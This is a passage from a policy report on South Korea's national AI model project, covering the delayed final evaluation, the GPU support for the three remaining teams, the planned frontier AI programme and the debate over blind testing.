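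In September, reports spread that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon denied this on 29 September. The ministry had planned to choose the final two teams by the end of 2026, but now expects to do so in mid-February 2027. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January to improve their models. Each receives about 1,000 B200 GPUs for the half-year, at a cost of roughly 40 billion won per team.

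The government also plans a separate programme for "frontier" models, those close to the best in the world. It wants to invest 4.7 trillion won, about 39 times the cost of the three teams' GPUs for this half-year, and to attract a similar amount from private investors. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, quotes Ryu as saying that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that Korea could come close to China's best open models. He also wanted to replace the vague 95% target with a specific goal. 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, describes a more ambitious aim of surpassing the Chinese models.

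The two finalists will not automatically join the new programme, which will also be open to companies outside the project. At a briefing on 2 October, Ryu said that he was still considering whether to support them in 2027 as originally planned (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). That night the ministry stated that the planned support would go ahead.

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both programmes. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), he says that companies and public bodies would probably choose a frontier model over the project's models if they could get one. Bae argues that many industries need cheaper, faster or more specialised models instead. Both could be right, but Bae's argument supports a different contest from the one the ministry designed in 2025, which aimed for performance close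 to the world's best.

The timing is also awkward, because the ministry wants to open applications for the frontier programme in December, once parliament approves the budget, while the three teams will still be preparing for their final evaluation.

The ministry is again discussing the criteria with the teams. This time, Ryu said, it will ask each company to confirm in writing that it has understood them. One proposal would hide company and model names from the users. Officials had doubted that this would work, because a user might identify a model by questioning it. An industry source told ZDNet Korea in early November that the talks were moving towards blind testing anyway, but the ministry had not yet decided.
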